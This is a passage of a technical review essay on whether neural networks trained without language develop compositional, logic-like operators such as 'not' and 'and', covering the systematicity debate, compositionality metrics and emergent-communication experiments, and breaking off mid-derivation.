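# Whether compositional, logic-like structure arises in neural representations trained without language

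## What would it mean for a network to have "not" and "and"?

An artificial neural network is a computer program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights until the network does a task well, such as sorting photographs or predicting the next frame of a video game. Each layer of the network encodes the input as a list of numbers, called a vector, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. An encoder is the part of the network that produces the representation, and a decoder is the part that uses it to produce an output.

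A network learns these vectors in training, and they need not have a structure that a person would recognize. Human language does have one. Someone who knows the words "red" and "not" understands "not red" at first hearing, and "not" means the same thing in "not square" and in "not both red and square". Since the 1980s researchers have argued over whether neural networks contain anything comparable. Language models make this hard to settle, because "not" and "and" occur throughout the text they learn from. If a network trained only on pictures or games still learned to treat negation and conjunction as general operations, that structure would have to come from something other than language, perhaps the world it observed or the task it was given.

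### Four objects and two codes

Suppose the world holds four objects: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. An encoder has to give each of them a vector of its own. Two of the many ways to do so are these:

| Object | Compositional code | Holistic code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Red square | (1, −1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Blue circle | (−1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
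| Blue square | (−1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

In the compositional code, the first number gives the colour and the second gives the shape. Each object's vector is the sum of its colour and shape vectors, so red (1, 0) plus square (0, −1) gives (1, −1) for the red square. A code is compositional when the representations of the parts, and the way they combine, determine the representation of the whole. The holistic code gives every object its own slot, as in a list, so the red square is no closer to the red circle than to the blue circle.

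A decoder can read colour from either code. In the holistic code, an object is red if the first two numbers add up to 1. So being able to decode colour from a representation does not show that the code builds objects out of colours. In the compositional code, a missing object's vector can be calculated from the other three. For example, blue circle plus red square minus red circle is (−1, 1) + (1, −1) − (1, 1) = (−1, −1), which is the blue square. The same sum in the holistic code gives (−1, 1, 1, 0), which does not represent any of the four objects.

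*Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) gives a general definition of compositionality. Take an input x with parts a and b, an encoder f, and a rule ∗ for combining two vectors into one. The encoder is compositional if f(x) = f(a) ∗ f(b) for every such input. The paper also proves that if any rule is allowed, some rule will always fit, as long as each input breaks down into parts in its own distinct way. For the holistic code, the rule would be a table with four entries, the first recording that red and circle make (1, 0, 0, 0). Calling a code compositional therefore means little until someone specifies which combining rules count, such as addition. Real codes fit even those rules only roughly, so researchers score the fit numerically.

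### Attributes, conditions and operators

A network with the compositional code represents colour separately from shape. Concluding from this that the network has a kind of logic would conflate three claims of very different strength.

Claim (a) is that the network encodes attributes separately. To show this, a researcher would change only an object's colour and find that the representation moves in the same direction by the same amount, whatever the object's shape.

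Claim (b) is that some unit computes a fixed logical condition, such as "red and not square". A very simple unit can do this. Let r be 1 for red objects and 0 for others, and let s be 1 for squares and 0 for others. A unit that switches on when r − s is above one half is on for the red circle, where r − s is 1. It stays off for the red square and the blue circle, where r − s is 0, and for the blue square, where it is −1. To establish the claim, a researcher would record the unit's activity on every combination of colour and shape, then change that activity directly to see whether the network's output changes accordingly. If an experiment uses only two shapes, "not square" and "circle" pick out the same objects, so the unit could just as well be a detector of red circles. Testing a red triangle would distinguish the two, because the r − s unit switches on for it and a detector of red circles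 would not.

Claim (c) is that the network has an operator, which is one fixed map on representations that has the same effect on meaning whatever content it is applied to. For "not" and "and", this effect can be described in terms of denotations. A denotation is the set of objects that a message or representation picks out, so "red" denotes the red circle and the red square. "Not" has to turn a denotation into the set of all objects outside it, and "and" has to turn two denotations into their overlap. To test for "not", a researcher would look for a map that takes the representation of "red" to that of "not red" and the representation of "circle" to that of "not circle". The researcher would then apply the same map, unchanged, to a content not used in the search, such as "red and square". The decoder should treat the output as denoting the other three objects. Applying the map again to that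 output should lead back to the red square.

Encoding attributes separately does not provide such a map. Flipping the sign of the colour number turns the red circle into the blue circle, which works as "not red" only if the world has just two colours. If green things are added, "not red" covers blue and green, but the flip still gives only blue. Even with two colours, flipping both signs turns the red circle into the blue square, while "not a red circle" should cover all three other objects. Addition has similar problems as a version of "and". Red plus circle correctly gives the red circle, but circle plus circle gives (0, 2), which is no object's code, though "circle and circle" just means "circle". Red plus blue gives (0, 0), the same as adding nothing, though "red and blue" describes something this world cannot contain. The code has vectors for single objects and their attributes, and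 "not a red circle" is neither. A network needs some way to represent conditions before it can negate them.

A collection of units with fixed conditions is not an operator either. A unit for "red and not square" and another for "blue and not circle" each have their own weights, and they share nothing that computes "not". Two colors and two shapes make four objects, which form 16 possible sets, counting the empty one. A network with a unit for each set could answer every question about this world that can be built from "and" and "not", using only a list. The list grows quickly as attributes are added, however. Three two-valued attributes make 8 objects and 256 sets, four make 16 objects and 65,536 sets, and five make more than four billion sets. A perfect score in a toy world is therefore weak evidence for an operator. Success on new conditions in a larger world is much better evidence, though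 the researcher still has to find the map.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew the same distinction in their 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which compares two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The first is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The labels are only for the reader, since the "A&B" node has no parts and the network would run the same under any other labels. The second machine writes expressions on a tape and follows a single rule, writing P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears. That rule also takes "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)" to "A or B or C", with no extra wiring. The labelled node is a case of claim (b), and the rule on the tape is a case of claim (c).

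Fodor and Pylyshyn also did not count features as parts. A representation of a cup may include the feature "has a handle", but the feature does not belong to the concept of a cup in the way that "Mary" belongs to the sentence "John loves Mary". This matters when a representation has to describe more than one thing. A list of features for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" may record that someone feels something toward Mary without recording whether it is love or hate. The compositional code has the same weakness. The vectors for a scene with a red circle and a blue square add up to (0, 0), and so do the vectors for a scene with a red square and a blue circle. Both the list and the code lack binding, a record of which property belongs to which object.

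### What counts as "without language"

In the strictest sense, "trained without language" means that no text reaches the network in any form. An autoencoder, which learns to compress an image into a short vector and rebuild the image from it, can train on pictures alone. A world model, which learns to predict how a game or environment changes, can train on a record of moves and outcomes. But people still choose the pictures, and a collection in which every colour appears with every shape already has the structure that the autoencoder might later reproduce.

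A looser sense of "trained without language" allows class labels. An image classifier is never given the word "zebra", only pictures labeled with category numbers, such as 340. But somebody decided what belongs in category 340 with the word in mind, and the classifier is trained to match those decisions. These labels carry over many of a language's nouns but very little of its grammar. For example, a list of animal categories does not normally include "not a zebra".

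Some networks see no words but are trained on tasks or data that people chose using descriptions or logical formulas. Andreas trained one on images of handwritten digits that varied in digit, digit colour, background colour and stroke. The network received two images that illustrated a concept and had to judge whether a third image fitted it. Every concept was either a single attribute or a conjunction of attributes, such as the digit 8 on a black background. After 9,000 training examples, the network judged an average of 75.2 percent of new cases correctly over ten runs. A perfect score was impossible because the two example images did not always determine the concept. The designer had used conjunction to define the correct answers, so a network that learned to represent conjunctions would have been recovering something built into its task. The task included no negated concepts, so it gave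 the network no comparable reason to develop "not".

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar on a far larger scale. The networks that behave most like symbol systems learned from data that symbol systems produced, including natural language, computer code and mathematics. Networks trained on first-person video, which is closer to what a child takes in, do not yet have strong symbolic abilities.

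The significance of a positive result therefore depends on how the network was trained. If a network trained only to compress unlabelled images had an operator for "not", that would suggest that ordinary perception can produce one. Finding the same operator in a network rewarded for answering questions that use "not" would be a smaller discovery, because it would show only that networks can learn negation when the task requires it.

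### The dispute since 1988

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, which models the mind as a neural network. Their main argument rests on what they called systematicity, the observation that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". We would expect this if thoughts have parts, as sentences do, because the same parts and the same rule produce both. But if each thought is a node without parts, a mind could have any collection of thoughts. It could, for example, draw the right conclusion from premises with one, three or five conjuncts but not from premises with two, four or six.

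They extended the argument to animals without language. They wrote that it would be odd to find an animal that could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. They conceded that this was an empirical question but said they would bet that no such animal exists. If they were right, systematic thought does not depend on language, and the challenge extends to networks trained without it. They also accepted that a network could implement a symbol system, just as a computer's circuits do. In their view, the explanation would then lie in the symbol system, and the network would be an implementation detail.

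Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, proposed that networks could represent parts and wholes with the tensor product representation, which multiplies a vector for each role by a vector for whatever fills it. He held that a pattern of activity spread over many units can have constituents, and that the critics had failed to appreciate this. But according to Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, he agreed with the critics that systematicity follows almost automatically in a symbolic system and takes considerable ingenuity to achieve in a network.

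The argument then turned to what an explanation of systematicity must do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the main exchanges. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that people can train a network to be systematic, but can equally train one to recognize "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John", so any systematicity it has is a lucky accident. David Chalmers objected that the original argument proves too much, because if no neural network can be systematic, neither can a brain. Others pointed out that a symbolic system can have the same gaps, depending on which rules its programmer writes. That last objection seems right. If neither kind of architecture guarantees systematicity by itself, what a network learns from and what its task rewards matter a great deal, and experiments can vary both.

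The dispute revived in 2023, when Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni announced that they had met the challenge. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a large collection of tiny invented languages in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations on neighbouring words, such as "repeat three times". The network saw a few examples from a new language and had to interpret a new string. Two groups have since retested the trained model. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that 179 of the 200 validation languages used combinations of operations that had occurred in training. When they gave the model each query ten times, it answered only 41 percent correctly on the language where it did worst. Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 new strings and tried each with every assignment of words to colours.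 The model was right under every assignment for 51 of the strings and under none for 25.

Their most telling result is that the model could learn a new word for "repeat n times" when n was between two and eight, but not when n was one or nine. The training languages contained rules that produced between two and eight discs, and even within that range the model learned less reliably as n grew. It had therefore not acquired an operator in the sense of claim (c).

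Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that even flawless answers would not have settled the matter. They imagine a language with exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, which matches the world of four coloured shapes almost exactly. A mind could store the four as a list and never make a mistake. But a list doesn't explain why all four should be on it, and if every mind of this kind had all four, that would still need explaining. They conclude that the 1988 challenge is still unmet. Their standard is demanding, and a researcher who wants to know whether one particular trained network contains an operator does not have to show that every network must. Even so, that network's correct answers could come from a stored list.

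Griffiths and colleagues, including Lake, interpret the evidence the opposite way. Modern networks now produce much of the behaviour that people once cited as evidence for symbols in the mind, and humans are not perfectly systematic either. They argue that such behaviour can no longer be used to decide between the two accounts, and they call for tasks that better distinguish the two and for closer study of what happens inside the networks. They leave open whether a network needs long experience with symbolic systems to become compositional or can get there another way.

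## How is compositional structure measured?

Several measures of compositional structure come from emergent communication experiments, in which two networks learn to solve a task together using messages with no preset meaning. A sender network receives an object, such as a red square, and produces a short string of symbols. A receiver network has to identify the object from the string. Researchers can list every object alongside its message. Other measures come from the study of autoencoders and apply directly to vectors. Nearly all of these measures assume particular combining rules, and the choice of rules can determine the result.

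### Comparing distances

The usual measure for messages is topographic similarity, which rests on the idea that similar objects should have similar messages. For every pair of objects, a researcher counts the attributes on which they differ and the single-symbol insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one object's message into the other's. The score is the rank correlation between these two lists of distances. It is 1 when the pairs come in the same order on both lists, about 0 when the lists are unrelated, and negative when similar objects tend to have dissimilar messages. Recent work such as *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) still relies on topographic similarity.

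Suppose a sender names the four coloured shapes with the letters a and b: red circle is aa, red square is ab, blue circle is bb and blue square is ba. The first letter gives the colour. To find the shape, the receiver has to compare the two letters, because a repeated letter means a circle and a switch means a square. A plain code would instead use a second-place a for every circle and b for every square, which changes the blue circle to ba and the blue square to bb. These are the six pairwise distances:

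| Pair | Attributes that differ | Edits, plain code | Edits, repeat-or-switch code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 (aa, ab) | 1 (aa, ab) |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 (aa, ba) | 2 (aa, bb) |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 (aa, bb) | 1 (aa, ba) |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 (ab, ba) | 1 (ab, bb) |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 (ab, bb) | 2 (ab, ba) |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 (ba, bb) | 1 (bb, ba) |

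The plain code matches the attribute distances exactly, so it scores 1. For the other code, each column has four 1s and two 2s. The average is 4/3, so each 1 is 1/3 below it and each 2 is 2/3 above it. Because each column has only two distinct values, the rank correlation equals the ordinary correlation. The products of the paired deviations are 1/9 twice and −2/9 four times, which add up to −6/9. Dividing by 12/9, the sum of the squared deviations in either column, gives −0.5.

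The repeat-or-switch code follows a short rule but still gets a negative score, because edit distance compares letters between messages, while the rule depends on how the letters within one message relate. The score also changes with the number of values per attribute. In the general form of the rule, colours and shapes are numbered from 0. The first letter gives the colour and the second gives colour plus shape, starting again from 0 when the numbers run out. With two values per attribute, this is the repeat-or-switch code. With three values the same rule scores 0, and with 25 it scores 0.46.

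There are 256 ways to assign the four two-letter messages to the four objects, and 24 of them give every object a different message. Eight of the 24 are plain codes. The other 16 resemble the repeat-or-switch code, in which one letter encodes a single attribute and the other depends on both, and they all score −0.5. With so few objects and messages, every code that distinguishes all the objects follows some simple rule. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) compares how quickly networks learn all 256 assignments and finds that they learn the plain codes fastest of the 24. They learn the four assignments that give every object the same message even faster, but those are useless for communication.

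Human languages often break the assumption behind topographic similarity. The Spanish ending "-amos" expresses first person, plural and present tense together, and English "sang" marks the past by changing a vowel inside the verb. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (Gilberti, Storks and Dai, 2025) therefore adds a "fused" version of the score, which treats two attributes as one, recomputes the correlation, and takes the highest value over all pairs of attributes. If that value exceeds the ordinary score, the code probably fuses those two attributes. Free word order and synonyms also lower topographic similarity, so *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) reports separate measures for them. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026), even the intended perfect code scores below 1, and the paper reports each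 result as a fraction of that score.

### Looking at one symbol at a time

*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) introduced two measures with stricter assumptions. Both use entropy, which is uncertainty measured in bits, and mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another.

Positional disentanglement, or posdis, tests whether each place in the message is about one attribute only. For each position, a researcher finds the attribute about which the symbol there carries most information, I₁, and the runner-up, I₂. With H as the entropy of the symbol at that position, the score is the average over positions of

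(I₁ − I₂) / H.

In the plain code, each letter carries one bit about its own attribute and none about the other, so the score is 1. In the repeat-or-switch code, the first letter also scores 1, but the second scores 0 because "a" appears there for both the red circle and the blue square, which share neither colour nor shape. The average is 0.5, even though the shape can't be identified without the second letter.

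Bag-of-symbols disentanglement, or bosdis, applies the same formula to the number of times each symbol occurs, regardless of position. It suits codes in which order doesn't matter, as in "cats and dogs". It reverses the ranking of the two example codes. In the repeat-or-switch code, messages for circles contain two a's or none and messages for squares contain exactly one, so the count fully determines the shape but only partly determines the colour, and the code scores 1/3. In the plain code, the count is equally informative about both attributes, so the score is 0. The plain code would score 1 if it used different letters for colours and shapes.

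To show how far the three measures can diverge, Chaabouni and colleagues wrote three miniature languages for 16 objects. One uses two symbols for the first attribute and one for the second. It has a posdis of 1, the maximum, but a topographic similarity of 0.82 and a bosdis of 0.42. Another has a separate symbol for every attribute value and allows the symbols in any order. Its bosdis is 1 and its posdis is 0.43. Across the languages that their trained networks invented, topographic similarity had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with posdis and 0.38 with bosdis. One network's code may therefore be more compositional than another's on one measure but not on another.

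Posdis rewards languages in which each symbol refers to one element of the input regardless of its context, a property that *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) calls "naïve compositionality". Newer measures often assume this property too. For example, *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (2026) matches each bit of meaning to the single bit of the signal that best predicts it. In the repeat-or-switch code, no single letter predicts the shape, so this measure would give shape the worst possible value. *CtD* (2026) uses five measures, including posdis and bosdis, which is a reasonable precaution as long as they do not all share this assumption.

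### Disentanglement scores for vectors

Posdis and bosdis adapt an idea from research on autoencoders. Disentanglement is the degree to which separate parts of a representation encode separate factors of the data, such as shape and size. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, review the common scores, all of which require a researcher to know the true factors:

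- The beta-VAE score holds one factor fixed and varies the others. A simple classifier then has to tell which factor was fixed from how much each number in the representation varies.
- The FactorVAE score does the same but gives the classifier only the position of the number that varies least.
- The SAP score asks, for each factor, how much better the best single number predicts it than the second-best does.
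- The mutual information gap (MIG) makes the same comparison in bits.
- The DCI scores come from a model trained to predict each factor from all the numbers. The disentanglement part is high when each number matters for only one factor.

One of two flaws Mahon and colleagues found is that most scores match each factor to its most informative number, even if that number is already matched to another factor. They imagine a representation made of two numbers, where the first predicts both colour and shape with 75 percent accuracy and the second is noise. If the second number also predicted shape, with 70 percent accuracy, the representation would be closer to the goal of one number per factor, but its SAP, MIG and DCI scores would fall.

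The other flaw involves the same kind of dependence as the repeat-or-switch code. Suppose one number gives the colour, and two other numbers agree when the object is red and differ when it is blue. Neither of those two is informative alone, so scores that test numbers one at a time don't detect that together they also give the colour. Testing single symbols made a rule-governed message code seem less structured than it is, but testing single numbers can make an entangled vector code seem cleanly separated. Mahon and colleagues propose a test called neuron knockout, which removes the number assigned to a factor and trains a small network to predict the factor from the rest. If the prediction remains accurate, the factor was also encoded elsewhere.

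In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested three widely used scores on encoders built by formula, so any wrong score had to come from the measure rather than from training. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with one number in the representation and averages the correlations. It gave a perfect score to an encoder that kept a single factor and discarded the rest. When the true factors were strongly correlated, it gave a score close to 1 to an encoder that mixed them all. It gave 0.83 to pure noise when there were only twice as many samples as numbers in the representation, because with so many numbers, some will match a factor by chance. Joshi and colleagues consider the score unreliable unless there are more than ten samples per number, so a few hundred samples are far too few for a layer of 4,096 numbers.

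The DCI disentanglement score also had problems, such as rising for mixed representations as they grew longer. R² was the most robust metric. It measures how well a linear formula can recover the factors from the whole representation, but it cannot show whether each factor has its own number or is spread across all the numbers.

### Rebuilding the whole from its parts

Tree reconstruction error, which Andreas introduced, tests whether a network's representations combine parts by a given rule. The researcher describes each input as a tree of parts, such as (red, circle), and chooses a combining rule and a distance measure between representations. An optimizer then fits one vector for each part, such as "red" or "circle", so that the combined vectors are as close as possible to the network's actual representations. The error is the average remaining distance, so a lower error means the representations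 are more compositional. When the rule is addition, the method tests for linear factorization, meaning that each representation is approximately the sum of one vector for each attribute value present.

In the repeat-or-switch code, if a is written as 1 and b as −1, the four objects become (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). With addition as the rule, the colour vectors can reproduce the first number perfectly. The second number is 1 for the red circle and the blue square and −1 for the other two, and any sum of a colour term and a shape term has an average error of at least 1 on it. Applying a fixed linear map to each part before adding does not reduce this error. If the rule may multiply, however, red = 1, blue = −1, circle = 1 and square = −1 give the second number exactly, so the total error is zero and the code is perfectly compositional, rather than half compositional as it is under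 addition.

To check the measure, Andreas applied it to vectors for two-word English phrases. The error was low for phrases such as "polo shirt" and high for phrases such as "lip service", and it had a correlation of −0.34 with people's ratings of how literal the phrases were. However, the error is also very low when a sender produces the same message for every object, because identical vectors are easy to rebuild. Andreas found that many low-error codes in communication games were of roughly this kind, so a low error is weak evidence of compositional structure unless the code also distinguishes the inputs.

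### The length of the shortest description

Tree reconstruction error needs a person to supply the parts, and a network may have divided the world differently. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, try to avoid this with a definition based on compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a thing, K, is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Let Z be a large table of representations, one row for each input. The definition assumes that the shortest program for Z works in three steps. It describes each row with a "sentence" of discrete symbols, applies a function f that turns sentences into vectors, and corrects the remaining errors. With W standing for all the sentences, the score is

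C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W),

where K(Z|W) is the length of f plus the corrections. A score is high when the representations take many bits to describe but the step from sentences to vectors takes few. The constant code, which tree reconstruction error treats so kindly, scores low because K(Z) is tiny. So does an arbitrary code, because f has to be a long list. For 25 colours and 25 shapes the list has 625 entries, while a function that gives each colour and each shape its own vector and joins them needs only 50. The larger version of the repeat-or-switch code needs one more instruction, for the addition. On this definition it comes just below the plain code and far above an arbitrary one, which seems the right place for it.

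No program can compute K exactly, and finding the best sentences for a trained network is a hard search that Elmoznino and colleagues left for future work. They tested the full definition on artificial data whose shortest program they knew. For trained networks, they used a version in which the sentences are given, such as the messages of a communication game. A fresh network reads the messages one at a time and predicts each object before learning the answer, and its total prediction loss is the estimate of K(Z|W). Networks trained to communicate in the ordinary way produced a code with a score of 1, the minimum, meaning the messages did not help compress the objects. This estimate depends on what the fresh network can easily learn, so a code with a short but hard-to-learn rule could also look arbitrary.

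Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) propose another definition in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, based on how much information it takes to describe the best model of a whole, given the best models of its parts. In their example, a block of code occurs once in each of two programs. Turning it into a reusable function becomes worthwhile only when the programs are joined, so the function is new structure that belongs to the whole. This definition needs no list of meanings, but they apply it to strings and images, not to the representations inside a network.

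Another approach measures regularity and variation separately. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, developed a faster way to estimate the entropy of vectors, so that researchers can use such measures to track a network's representations throughout training, even in models with 12 billion parameters.

### A hand-built code with a negation sign

All the codes discussed so far describe an object by listing its attributes, so "blue circle" refers to things that are both blue and circles. In *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) call such codes trivially compositional and ask whether the usual measures can detect any other kind of compositionality.

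Negation is the simplest case that overlap cannot handle. A set can be written as a list of four numbers, one for each of the four coloured shapes, with 1 for members and 0 for the rest. In the order red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square, "red" is (1, 1, 0, 0) and "not red" is (0, 0, 1, 1). If "not" denoted a set, combining it with "red" by overlap would multiply each number by a fixed 0 or 1. This can turn a 1 into a 0 but never a 0 into a 1, and "not red" has 1s in two places where "red" has 0s. So "not" cannot denote a set. Instead, it is the operation that subtracts each number from 1.

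Korbak and colleagues wrote nine codes by hand. One was trivially compositional, two were unstructured, and six combined meanings in other ways. In one of the six, the length of a message depended on which attributes the receiver needed. Another, the negation code, described only two shapes. Each message began with a letter for the colour, followed by x for a box or !x for a circle, so a blue box was ax and a blue circle was a!x. They scored the codes on seven measures, including topographic similarity, posdis, bosdis and tree reconstruction error with a linear combining rule. Most measures gave low scores to most of the six, and only tree reconstruction error gave high scores to all of them.

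Negation was among the easier cases, and several other measures also scored it as compositional, but this is weaker evidence of negation than it appears. With only two shapes, "not a box" and "circle" again describe the same objects, so !x behaves like an ordinary two-character word for "circle". Even for tree reconstruction error, the researchers described the inputs as (blue, circle), not (blue, not box). The method would have fitted the code just as well if the word for a circle had been yz. The high scores show that colour and shape combine by rule, but they would be the same if the code contained no negation.

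### Why any code can seem to contain "not"

Andreas showed that an unrestricted rule fits every code. A similar problem arises when a researcher looks for a map from each condition's vector to the vector of its negation. If each of the 16 sets that can be formed from the four coloured shapes is given a different random vector, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the set from its vector, take the complement, and output the complement's vector without error. Because the map itself computes the negation, it can fit any code that gives different meanings different vectors, and a perfect fit shows only that the code does this.

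Korbak and colleagues ran into this problem when they replaced the linear rule in tree reconstruction error with a small neural network. Even the random codes then scored well. The same problem could also affect the maps for "and" and "or" that Jesse Mu and Noah Goodman fitted to the messages of communicating networks. Researchers have four main remedies, each for a different part of the problem.

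The researcher can decide in advance to allow only simple maps. Requiring the map to be linear may not be enough, because a linear map on vectors of 512 numbers can send 512 independent vectors anywhere. With only 16 conditions, almost any code that uses 512 numbers therefore has a linear "not". A much stricter option is to allow only subtraction from a fixed vector c, which is how "not" works on the lists of 0s and 1s, with c = (1, 1, 1, 1). Applying this map twice returns the original vector, as "not" requires. It also predicts that the vectors for a condition and its negation add up to the same c for every condition. Adding a nonzero fixed vector cannot work as "not", because adding it twice does not return the original vector.

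If the researcher fits the map on "red" and "blue" and tests it on held-out content such as "circle", the fitting data should include neither "circle" nor "not circle", because a pair that appears in one direction reveals the answer in the other. On random vectors, no map can do better than chance at this test.

**Random-network baselines.** Regularity in a representation can also come from the input. In the games of Chaabouni and colleagues, the sender receives each object as one block of numbers per attribute. An untrained linear layer turns this input into an exact sum of vectors, one for each attribute value, so its tree reconstruction error under addition would be zero before training. Only the difference between the trained network and a random one can be attributed to learning. Joshi and colleagues likewise recommend reporting the score of an encoder that carries no information.

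The same precaution was useful in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026), a study of language models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a representation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. The study estimated how much of a model's behaviour remains unexplained when each vector counts separately. The unexplained part was smaller for the dictionary vectors than for randomly rotated coordinates in all 33 comparisons. It also shrank from early to late layers in eight of nine cases, but it shrank with the random rotations too, so the dictionary could not be the whole reason for the trend.

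**Causal tests.** The rest of the network may ignore a pattern found in the vectors, so researchers also have to change the representation and watch the output. Chaabouni and colleagues did this with a language that used three-symbol messages to describe two attributes, each with 100 possible values. They kept one symbol in place and shuffled the others across messages. With only the third symbol intact, the receiver still identified the first attribute 89 percent of the time, and with only the second intact, it identified the second attribute 68 percent of the time. This showed that the receiver used those positions separately. With another language that communicated equally well but had a posdis of 0.05, the receiver could not identify either attribute more than 8 percent of the time from any single symbol.

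The corresponding test for "not" is to give the decoder the map's output for "circle". A flexible map that identifies the set and looks up its complement would also pass, because its output is a genuine vector for "not circle". Passing is therefore evidence for an operator only if the map is too simple to compute the negation itself and has never been fitted to "circle" or its negation.

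## Do communicating networks develop negation and conjunction?

In *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, Andreas and Klein (2017) looked for "not", "and" and "or" in the messages of a network that had never received any text. They tried to build each operator as a map from messages to messages and then checked whether the receiving network interpreted the results as logic requires, rather than scoring how regular the messages were. Their result for "not" remains the most direct evidence that such an operator can form without language.

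### Reading one message in many scenes

The network played a game that people had played in an earlier research project. A speaker and a listener see the same scene of 1 to 20 objects. The speaker knows the objects' attributes and which objects are the targets, and the listener must identify the targets from what the speaker communicates. The earlier project collected 4,170 descriptions from human speakers for 273 of these games, with a logical formula for each description.

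In the network's version, the speaker is an encoder that takes the scene and the targets and produces a message of 64 numbers. The listener is a decoder that takes the message and one object's features and predicts whether that object is a target. Andreas and Klein trained the two together on randomly generated scenes until they made almost no mistakes. They gave the network none of the human descriptions.

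Near-perfect play does not show what a message means. If the targets are a red circle and a red square and everything else in the scene is blue, the message could mean "red", "not blue" or "identical to one of these two objects", and the listener would choose correctly with any of these meanings. Andreas and Klein therefore kept the message fixed and gave the decoder other scenes. Its decisions about every object form a table of what the message refers to in each scene. They made the same kind of table for a human description by applying its formula to the same scenes. If the two tables match completely, the message and the description probably mean the same thing.

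The network's messages often behaved like human descriptions of the same targets. The most common human formula correctly predicted 92 percent of the decoder's decisions about single objects, every decision in 63 percent of the scenes, and the whole table for 35 percent of the messages. A "literal" rule, which accepts only objects identical to one of the original targets, correctly predicted 74, 27 and 5 percent, respectively.

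### Fitting a map for each operator

To find "not", Andreas and Klein picked pairs of human formulas in which one negates the other, such as "red" and "not red". For each formula they looked for a network message with the same table. This gave them pairs of messages, f and f′, with opposite meanings. They then computed the 64-by-64 matrix N that minimizes the sum of squared differences between Nf and f′ across all the pairs. They applied N to messages from test scenes and had the decoder interpret the results.

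For "and" and "or" they needed triples of messages, such as those for "red", "circle" and "red and circle". For each operator they fitted a matrix M that brings Mf + Mf′ as close as possible to the third message, where f and f′ are the first two. Both arguments share one matrix because their order should not matter.

The table shows how often three predictions agreed with the decoder's reading of the transformed messages:

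| Operator | Prediction | Single objects | Whole scenes | Full tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not | Random guess | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Not | Literal rule | 50% | 12% | 3% |
| Not | Logical negation | 97% | 81% | 45% |
| Or | Random guess | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Or | Literal rule | 58% | 9% | 1% |
| Or | Logical disjunction | 92% | 54% | 19% |
| And | Random guess | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| And | Literal rule | 81% | 19% | 1% |
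| And | Logical conjunction | 90% | 56% | 37% |

The figures fall from left to right partly because small errors compound. If errors were independent, an error rate of 3 percent per object would cause a mistake in about a quarter of scenes with ten objects. Still, an operator has to give the right denotation in every situation, and N did so for fewer than half of the messages, so it is only a good approximation to "not".

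The evidence for "and" is weaker than the 90 percent suggests, because the literal rule, which contains no logic, reaches 81 percent. Conjunctions such as "red and circle" tend to pick out a few similar objects, so a rule that accepts only those objects will usually be right. The case for "and" therefore depends on the results for whole scenes, where logic predicts 56 percent and the literal rule 19 percent.

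This experiment meets several of the standards for a convincing operator. The maps are simple, and the test is causal because the decoder has to act on the transformed message. The test messages came from other scenes, but Andreas and Klein do not report whether the conditions were also new. If "not red" occurred in both sets of scenes, N could have done well on it without generalizing to new conditions. They also report no comparison with an untrained network.

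### Why a linear map suits "not" better than "and"

When Andreas and Klein plotted the messages along their main directions of variation, negation looked roughly like reflection through a central point c, which sends f to 2c − f. This is the strict form of "not" described earlier, subtraction from a fixed vector, so applying it twice returns the original message. A matrix alone always sends the zero vector to itself, so N can match the reflection exactly only if c is zero or if some weighted sum of the message's numbers has the same nonzero value for every message, which lets N produce the 2c term.

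*"Not not bad" is not "bad"* (2013) had already proposed linear negation for word vectors. Its matrix reverses and shrinks the part of the vector that holds a word's value but leaves its domain unchanged, so "not red" would still be about colour. Applying the matrix twice gives a weakened version of the original. This suits everyday speech, where "not not bad" is milder than "bad", but not set complement, since taking the complement twice must give back exactly the original set.

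No linear map can do the same for "and". Suppose the rule for "x and y" is Mx + My, as in the experiment. Since "x and x" means x, we need

Mx + Mx = x,

so Mx has to be x/2 for every message x. The rule must then be

x and y = (x + y)/2,

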